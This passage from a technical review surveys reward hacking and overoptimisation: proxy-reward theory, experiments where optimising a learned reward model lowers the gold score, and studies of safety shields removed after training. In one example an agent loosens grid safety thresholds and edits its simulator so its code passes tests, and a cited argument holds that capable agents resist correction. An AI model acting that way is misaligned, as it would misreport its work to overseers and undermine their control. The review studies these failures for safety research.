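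Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a weaker test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than that base policy. If the base policy is the version that passed review, this is close to measuring whether the system has become worse since then. Suppose the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and optimisation produces a robot that cleans both and skips the kitchen. Its true return is 2, which is better than the 1.5 earned by a base policy that cleans each room half the time, but worse than the 2.7 earned by one that cleans each room nine times in ten. The same proxy can therefore do damage more easily when the checked version is better. This standard is achievable, unlike full unhackability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward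 Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its corrected rewards meet it.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the question as one about information. In their model, a designer has a true reward over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy for it. The agent learns how its environment works and picks the policy that maximises the proxy.

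The argument compares choosing a policy with choosing a reward, in both cases without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. An example of the first is giving a humanoid robot an untrained neural network. The robot would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result of choosing a policy this way the contemporary value, because such a policy roughly preserves the world as it is. In the second case, the chosen reward is given to a supremely capable agent, which would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary aim. They call the best average result of this the primordial value, and they argue that it is far lower in complex environments. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold V† between the two values. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an incompetent agent with the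 same bad reward would do little.

They then prove a lower bound on the number of bits that a safe proxy r̂ must carry about the true reward r*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The divergence on the right compares two biased coins. One lands heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the underlying reward. The divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible.

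The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the reward before knowing which outcomes will be achievable. In the paper's simplest case, outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be achievable. Since the designer can't tell which, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in most of the groups, and each group requires more information.

How demanding this is depends on the threshold, V̄ + σ̄/2 and p. With a threshold of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million judgements, which is a lot but conceivable. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent that maintains an energy grid. Describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designer might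 need millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures are guesses and do not follow from the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, whereas people and neural networks generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but the strength of their conclusion depends largely on the assumption that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. If an agent can nearly always reach some version of "the grid keeps running safely", p is close to 1 and the multiplier nearly disappears.

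Their last theorem concerns limited capability. The agent starts from the uninformed policies that look best to the designer and maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. If the starting policies differ in true value, then however few bits the proxy can carry, some proxy and some λ give a true value above the contemporary one. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. For small λ, the gain in true value is roughly λ times the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies, so even a slightly informative proxy helps at first. Harm comes later, when strong optimisation moves the agent to policies about which the proxy carries no information. The railway agent would fail even at small λ, because the covariance across its four settings is slightly negative.

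The theorem proves that some amount of optimisation is useful, but it doesn't show how to find that amount or guarantee a large gain. In practice, heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty ineffective.

### A scale for the damage

The comparison with an arbitrary goal has a flaw that its inventors later acknowledged. It relies on a prediction of what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is part of what the theory should establish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace both reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they get from a course of events that is statistically independent of their preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

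$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset},$$

where V^∅ is the baseline value, V^⊥ is the orthogonal value and η runs from 0 to 1. A robot that knocks over a vase brings V slightly below the baseline, so it does harm without causing a catastrophe. At η = 1 the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

In the worked example, a marker moves on a grid of 48 by 48 squares, with high rewards near one square and low rewards near another. People have already moved the marker close to the high-reward square and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from future human effort. The orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. Another example is the building game Minecraft, where a program of 12 symbols can fill the world with random blocks, but no program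 that short is likely to describe a city anyone wants.

The paper defines the drop but doesn't prove when an agent will cause it. Its baseline is also rather lenient for studying drift, because a system could lose much of the behaviour that reviewers verified and still not count as harmful, as long as it was better than no system. The base policy in *Correlated Proxies* is a better baseline for drift, though Marklund and colleagues point out that a single reference value isn't enough to distinguish a slight loss from a ruinous one.

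### What the theorems take for granted

Most of these results assume an objective fixed in advance, whereas developers revise theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can help a great deal. In the video feed, someone could let the robot raise revenue until x and y are both 2, then stop it. Their proof requires the robot to work slowly enough for people to react, and to sacrifice well-being only where doing so raises revenue. Without the second condition, switching the robot off at once gives the best guaranteed result. If the robot also holds the unmentioned attributes constant at each step, repeated revision leads to the best possible state. All this requires people to judge how much each attribute currently matters, including the ones they could not write into the proxy.

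A second assumption is that the optimiser eventually succeeds. Real training stops early or gets stuck, and Karwowski and colleagues saw the true return fall in only about a fifth of their experiments. Skalse and colleagues avoid this assumption, but as a result they can prove only that harm is possible. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens in the usual case, where a system is trained and then deployed with frozen weights, since it does not explicitly optimise anything once in use. The theorems apply better to a tuner that keeps running or an agent that keeps learning than to a system whose training has ended.

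The information bound also assumes that rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent produced them. In the energy-grid example, the agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The theorem doesn't cover a rule against touching the simulator, because such a rule applies to actions. Gates and shields are rules of this kind. The theorem also doesn't cover training an agent to imitate what people do. The bound is therefore of little use for analysing a system whose specification stays in force during optimisation, but more useful when engineers have removed the specification.

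### An argument for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the tail theorems to argue for a "principled limit" on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They begin with the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their name for the common belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective. The assumption fails because a finite model cannot represent the ideal solution, finite data misrepresent the world, and training stops before it finds the best available model. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. So there is always a gap between intention and behaviour, and nobody can write down the distribution of that gap, because nobody can write down the true goal.

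From this they conclude that the strong form is a "plausible default" under continued optimisation, and that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. They add that the failure would end in loss of control, because capable agents tend to seek resources and resist correction whatever their goals (instrumental convergence).

The first half of this argument is sound, but the step to a default is much weaker. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing how thick a tail is gives no evidence that it is thick. Maier and colleagues reply that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But the sum of many independent thin-tailed errors is also thin-tailed, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't show that the total error is thick-tailed. They would need evidence that the individual errors are thick-tailed or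 tied to the goal in a harmful way. They also set aside the feedback between a model and its environment, which might strengthen their case. Their conclusion about loss of control depends on instrumental convergence, which they acknowledge some philosophers dispute.

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent, but these are two of the three errors they began with. Some of the imperfection that separates a model from its objective therefore also protects against pushing that objective too far. Every developer already applies such limits to some degree, and an argument that nobody can find the breaking point in advance gives them no way to decide how tight the limits should be.

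## Experiments in which the true reward is known

An argument can show that a breaking point exists, but finding it requires optimising a proxy while repeatedly measuring the true objective. For a language model, that means asking people to compare a great many answers. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a model in place of the people, and many later experiments use the same design.

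### A model in place of people

The researchers choose a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its score as the true objective. A starting policy generates pairs of answers to many prompts, and the researchers label the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels and then optimise the policy against the proxy. They record the gold score throughout this optimisation, but the optimiser never receives it.

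Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion, and a policy that usually had 1.2 billion. They made 100,000 labelled pairs and held back a tenth to test the proxies. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the distribution of kept answers changes, and its KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. With reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, the researchers have to measure the divergence.

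One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, and the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for single prompts are uneven, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Two curves and their peaks

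Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The average gold score R then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α reflects how much early optimisation gains and β how quickly the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1). The table shows these values for made-up coefficients.

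| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.3 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 | 403 |

In this example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt. It then declines slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Choosing from 60,000 answers keeps 93% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning loses its gain much sooner. Each training step starts from the policy the last one produced, and Gao and colleagues found that d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, a run that peaks at step 1,000 has lost its whole gain by about step 2,700.

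The peak for reinforcement learning is hard to predict because its location depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 106. But the curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stopped at 106 when the real peak was at 55 would still keep 93% of the gain. As in the answer-length example, an early review would not reveal the peak, because at a divergence of 6 the policy in the right-hand column has reached 70% of its best gold score and both scores are still rising.

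The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong at the very start, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

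Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

### The same shape in other systems

Developers now often have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this method using a cheap judge as the proxy and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the gold standard. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and graded it on a separate benchmark. Its gold score rose to 31.2% at around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the gold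 score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The curve also appears when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) that train a policy directly on preference pairs, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting policy. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and allowed seven different amounts of divergence from that policy. In place of a gold score, they used the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Where the limits on divergence were loose, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data.

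Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference comparisons covering too few of the possible answers. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A. A policy that gives each answer half the time fits these labels as well as possible, but so does a policy that always gives C, which nobody rated. Training can therefore move probability to unrated answers without penalty. Checking how accurately a policy ranks the preference pairs would not help much, because this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate under DPO and SLiC.

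The reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fits about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either formula, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Experiments have given different results on how the size of the policy affects over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found larger models less prone to decline, and in the experiments by Yang and colleagues the late losses show no clear trend between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses language models as judges, reports that larger policies peaked earlier when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, but did better when the judges gave only the verdict.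 A developer who finds a safe amount of optimisation for a small policy can't assume that the same amount is safe for a large one.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The developers have M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy picks blindly among the suitable answers, and the optimised policy may move away from it by a KL divergence of at most K. Its expected gain Δ over the starting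 policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two independent ways, one of which uses only the divergence. The starting policy chooses independently of the rewards, and a standard inequality shows that a policy within divergence K of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

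The other argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are suitable for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can do no better than find the best suitable answer in the data. The best of 2pM normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) in expectation. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one is the limit.

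Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this ceiling. The policy takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. Noisy labels change the constants for finite budgets but not the form.

One test of the predicted dependence on M used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from a full set with 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, best-of-n sampling used up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the peak was the highest average gold gain it reached. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²) when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% when they did.

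The fits are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels. The fitted lines have a free intercept and slope, so they test the shape of the relationship but not the height of the ceiling.

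Aouad and colleagues also worked without training policies, using best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Such results don't always carry over to actual training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

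### What this means for a validated proxy

The most favourable case is p = 1, where every compared answer suits every prompt. With M = 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2M) is 13.3, which limits the gain to 5.16σ. With 3 million, the logarithm is 15.6 and the limit is 5.59σ. Ten times the data raises the limit by only 8%, and doubling the 5.16σ limit would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons.

The useful amount of optimisation also has a limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing more divergence no longer raises the ceiling, even if the proxy score keeps improving. Ten times the data raises this limit by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 1.6 million answers per prompt if p = 1, but about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand. Aouad and colleagues do not estimate p, so a developer can use the formula to scale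 a known safe amount of optimisation with the amount of data, but not to find a safe amount to start from.

A divergence of 13.3 is also not a sensible place to stop reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained policies on much less data, and the gold score did not collapse until a divergence of about 200. The theorem limits how much a policy can gain within a given divergence, but an inefficient method may need much more divergence to achieve that gain.

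The theorem also does not predict a decline. If the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, the policy's expected gold reward in this model equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy can stop raising expected gold reward but cannot lower it. The declines in the experiments must come from proxies whose scores go beyond what the data support. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports results consistent with this. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty moved far from its starting point and performed badly, while a policy trained on a deliberately cautious reward model also moved far but performed well.

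Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's own answers. The theorem does not cover this, because it assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about the rewards. Wolf and colleagues tried it for four rounds, retraining the reward model each time. The decline shrank, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each round.

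Policies that continued from the previous round did worse, and some never recovered from early overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues had earlier calculated that retraining k times adds βd log k to the gold score. Their calculation assumes that each round continues from the last, as these policies did, and that the rounds split a fixed total distance between them. Wolf and colleagues instead ran 6,000 training steps in every round, so their result doesn't refute the calculation, but it does show that a new reward model may not repair a policy that an old one has already damaged.

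### Flawed proxies that cause no decline

A proxy can be wrong without causing the true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as best-of-n and similar methods optimise harder, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on where the errors lie in the proxy's ranking. For example, suppose each answer is worth its percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 0.99, except that the top 1% are worthless. A reviewer who checked random answers would find the proxy right 99 times in 100. The best of 10 answers would be worth 0.81 on average, the best of 100 would be worth 0.36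 and the best of 300 would be worth 0.05.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve can turn at most once, whatever the true reward, is too strong. Suppose the answers in the bottom half of the ranking are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0 and the top 0.1% are worth 1. Then the best of 3 is worth 0.61 on average, the best of 50 is worth 0.05 and the best of 5,000 is worth 0.99. The theorem needs an extra condition, for instance that the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without it, a developer who has passed one peak can't be sure it was the highest.

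Random errors are much less harmful than consistent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and used unit tests as the true reward, so they needed no gold model. During training they inverted all the test results for some groups of answers, choosing at random each time. With 20% of groups inverted, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with correct results. At 30% it lost about two points, and at 40% its score dropped substantially. There were few runs, and the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of almost three points.

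Inverting a group's results reverses the direction of its update. If this happens with probability q, and we ignore some details of the training algorithm, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2q of its normal strength, or 40% when q is 0.3. No kind of answer consistently scores too high, so the policy has no error to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a large model and 0.704 with a small one. A model's errors can depend on the answer, which may explain part of the drop, but the two models also differed in accuracy and each result comes from one run.

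The same experiments show that the true reward can fall even when the proxy is not flawed. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, peaked at 0.658 on the validation problems and ended at 0.505, although its training rewards contained no added errors. It may have overfitted the 374 training problems, or the training may have been unstable. Researchers who attribute a decline to the proxy should therefore include a run trained on the true reward.

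### Limits of the gold score and the divergence

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. In the riddle experiment, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, the gold score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

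The opposite error is also possible, because a gold model may underrate good answers of an unfamiliar kind. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge could not make its curve bend downwards, but errors that change with the policy might. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that human evaluators found a policy trained by standard reinforcement learning better by step 79 and much worse by step 158, while its proxy score rose throughout. The decline is therefore not just a product of gold models, though human and gold-model ratings may not peak at the same step.

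KL divergence is also only a rough measure of optimisation pressure. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither score, and a small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing the divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike.

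Even with one method, the same divergence can have different effects on different models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

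## Experiments in which a safety constraint is removed after training

The experiments with gold models keep one score fixed and vary how strongly training optimises against it. Control engineers have tested the removal of a specification more directly, by training a policy while a shield enforces a safety rule, then switching the shield off and running the policy again.

Switching off a shield is different from switching off a gate. In the sorting example, the reviewers' tests are the gate, and every version that got through could pass them by itself. If the engineer stops running the tests, the current version still works, and only later changes can cause problems. A shield corrects individual actions without changing the policy, so the policy may never have been safe by itself. In that case, it can fail as soon as the shield is removed, even if all training has stopped.

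### How a shield works

A shield needs a safety rule, a monitor that predicts whether an action would lead to a violation, and a way to choose a substitute. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write each rule as a function φ of the system's state s that is at least zero while the rule holds. In one of their tasks, a spacecraft approaches another to dock. Its speed v (in metres per second) at distance d (in metres) must satisfy

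$$\varphi(s) = 0.2 + 0.00205\,d - v \ge 0.$$

The speed limit is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. A spacecraft just under the limit may be unable to brake in time, so the monitor checks that the next state lies in a smaller safe set, from which the system can keep obeying the limit.

An explicit shield uses a formula for this set that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit shield simulates a backup controller from the predicted state and checks that the system would stay within the limits. If the action fails the check, a simplex shield switches to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) changes the action only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

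Where outcomes involve chance, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where P is the probability of moving to state s′ and V is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If a robot walking along the edge of a lava pit slips in with probability 0.1, a threshold of 0.01 rules out that step. A pre-shield removes such actions before the policy chooses, and a post-shield replaces them afterwards.

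The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) points out that the guarantee lasts only while the shield is in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* by Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) mentions two reasons why it can still make sense to remove a shield. The shield may be more cautious than the task requires, and a policy may be easier to analyse formally without it.

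### Why a shielded policy may not learn the rule

Suppose a spacecraft close to its target can either brake or thrust. Braking leads to docking and a reward of +1, and thrusting leads to a crash and a reward of −1. An agent without a shield tries both and soon learns to brake.

When an agent with a post-shield tries to thrust near the target, the shield brakes instead and the spacecraft docks. In the simplest set-up, the training record pairs the action the policy chose with the reward the substitute earned, so thrusting appears to earn +1, the same as braking. The policy may even come to favour thrusting, because thrusting is better farther from the target and neural networks generalise between similar states. Without the shield, thrusting near the target earns −1.

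A pre-shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them, so the agent never sees bad results that would correct its estimates of those actions' value. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the final policy is then likely to include unsafe actions.

Developers can try to fix this problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. They can also record the shield's substitute action instead of the one the policy chose, but then the training record contains no bad actions.

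### 880 agents, with the shield on and off

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 configurations. The configurations differed in the task, the type of shield, the learning algorithm and the treatment of interventions. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, the researchers froze each policy and tested it with and without the shield.

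The table shows how often agents docked in the two-dimensional task after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that learns from the current policy's actions.

| Shield | No penalty, shield on | No penalty, shield off | Penalty, shield on | Penalty, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit simplex | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Explicit simplex | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
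| Implicit ASIF | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Explicit ASIF | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

With three of the four shields, agents performed much worse once the shield was removed, and the penalty reduced the loss in each case. In three-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex shield and a penalty, agents succeeded 89% of the time with the shield and 92% without it.

The pendulum agents kept the pendulum upright in almost every test, with or without the shield, whether or not they had been penalised during training. This is probably because the reward already falls as the pendulum tilts, so the same behaviour earns reward and satisfies the safety rule. The one clear exception was a group of PPO agents whose training record contained the substituted actions. They kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the shield, but for an average of 65 without it.

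Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is more common with PPO than with soft actor-critic, the other algorithm they tried. But soft actor-critic agents docked in at most 11% of runs under any condition, so their success rates had little room to fall.

### How much of the loss comes from training with a shield

The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 overstates the shield's effect on learning. Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents with no shield and no safety penalty. In the same task, these agents docked 73% of the time with the implicit simplex shield on and 27% with it off. They had trained without a shield and could not have learned to depend on one, so its corrections must have made up for poor flying. Agents trained with the shield but no penalty flew no worse with it off than these agents did.

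The best results came from agents that trained without a shield but were penalised for breaking the speed limit. They docked in 93% of runs with no shield, twice the rate of the agents penalised for shield interventions. That comparison is a little unfair to shielded training, because the penalty for exceeding the limit was at least 0.1 per step, while the penalty for an intervention was only 0.001. The agents penalised for interventions still triggered the implicit simplex shield about 108 times per run in testing. At that rate, the penalties would total about 0.11 per run, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to later work.

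Docking rates are also a poor measure of whether agents obeyed the safety rule. Agents that were not penalised for interventions seem not to have become dependent on the explicit simplex shield, since they docked about as often without it. But without it they broke the speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps, while agents that had been penalised broke it only about once in a run of 700 steps.

Chance also plays a large part. Each agent starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made in training. Hamilton and colleagues say the seed determines whether an agent becomes dependent, and cite the wide spread of results within each group of ten. But the spread in docking rates can't show this, because pass-or-fail results that average 0.34 have a standard deviation of 0.47 whether every agent succeeds a third of the time or a few always succeed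 and the rest always fail.

The control groups give a better idea of how much luck affects success rates. Each of the four types of shield had its own control group of ten agents trained without a shield or penalty. These groups had nominally the same set-up, but their success rates in two-dimensional docking without a shield ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. The difference between a success rate of 0.34 without the intervention penalty and 0.46 with it could therefore be luck. The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is less likely to be luck, because the same ten agents were tested under both conditions.

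### Heavier penalties in a game of Snake

Könighofer and colleagues used a much larger penalty in a two-player version of the video game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. One shield blocked any move with more than a 1% chance of leading to a collision in the near future, and a looser one allowed risks of up to 50%. Some agents also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same as for losing a game. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the stricter one.

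| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed a problem. The rewards earned in training were misleading for anyone who planned to remove the shield, because the unshielded agent earned the least during training but won the most games afterwards.

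The penalty narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the tiny size of the penalty in the docking experiments can't fully explain dependence. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls on moves that could lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent gets its negative reward at the collision itself. That may make the rule harder to learn. They do not report how much these totals vary between training runs, and judging by the docking results, the variation could be considerable.

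### Removing the shield gradually

In both of those studies, the policy stopped learning before its final tests, whereas Carr and colleagues let learning continue after they removed the shield. This is closer to how drift might occur in a system that keeps training. They used six small grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps, in which the agent has only partial information about its position or surroundings. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In the removal experiments, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or applied it at random with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

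| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode. The count during gradual removal is small partly because the shield is still on some of the time, but that can't explain the small count after training.

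Carr and colleagues say gradual removal works because the agent sometimes takes an action that the shield would have blocked, and receives the negative reward. This fits the explanation that shields hide consequences from the training signal. But exposure to the consequences is not enough on its own, because agents that lost the shield suddenly also faced them, for about 4,000 episodes, and broke the rules in nearly half of those episodes. It seems to help if the agent experiences the consequences a few at a time, while most of its episodes still go well.

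After sudden removal, Carr's agents still committed half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield, whereas in Snake the agents trained without one did best. One likely reason is that Carr's tasks give little reward until the agent reaches a goal, which an untrained agent rarely does without help. In the maze, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit in about 47 steps. The shield therefore gave the agent successes to learn from, and the agent could keep learning after the shield was removed. The Snake agents received frequent rewards from the start and had no chance to adjust to the removal before the final test.

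### Adding a shield after training

Performance can also suffer when a safety constraint is added after training rather than removed. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. The average cost was 11,371 when they added a shield only after training, compared with 6,912 when the shield was in place throughout. A controller trained without the shield may rely on moves that the shield forbids, and then has to use substitutes.

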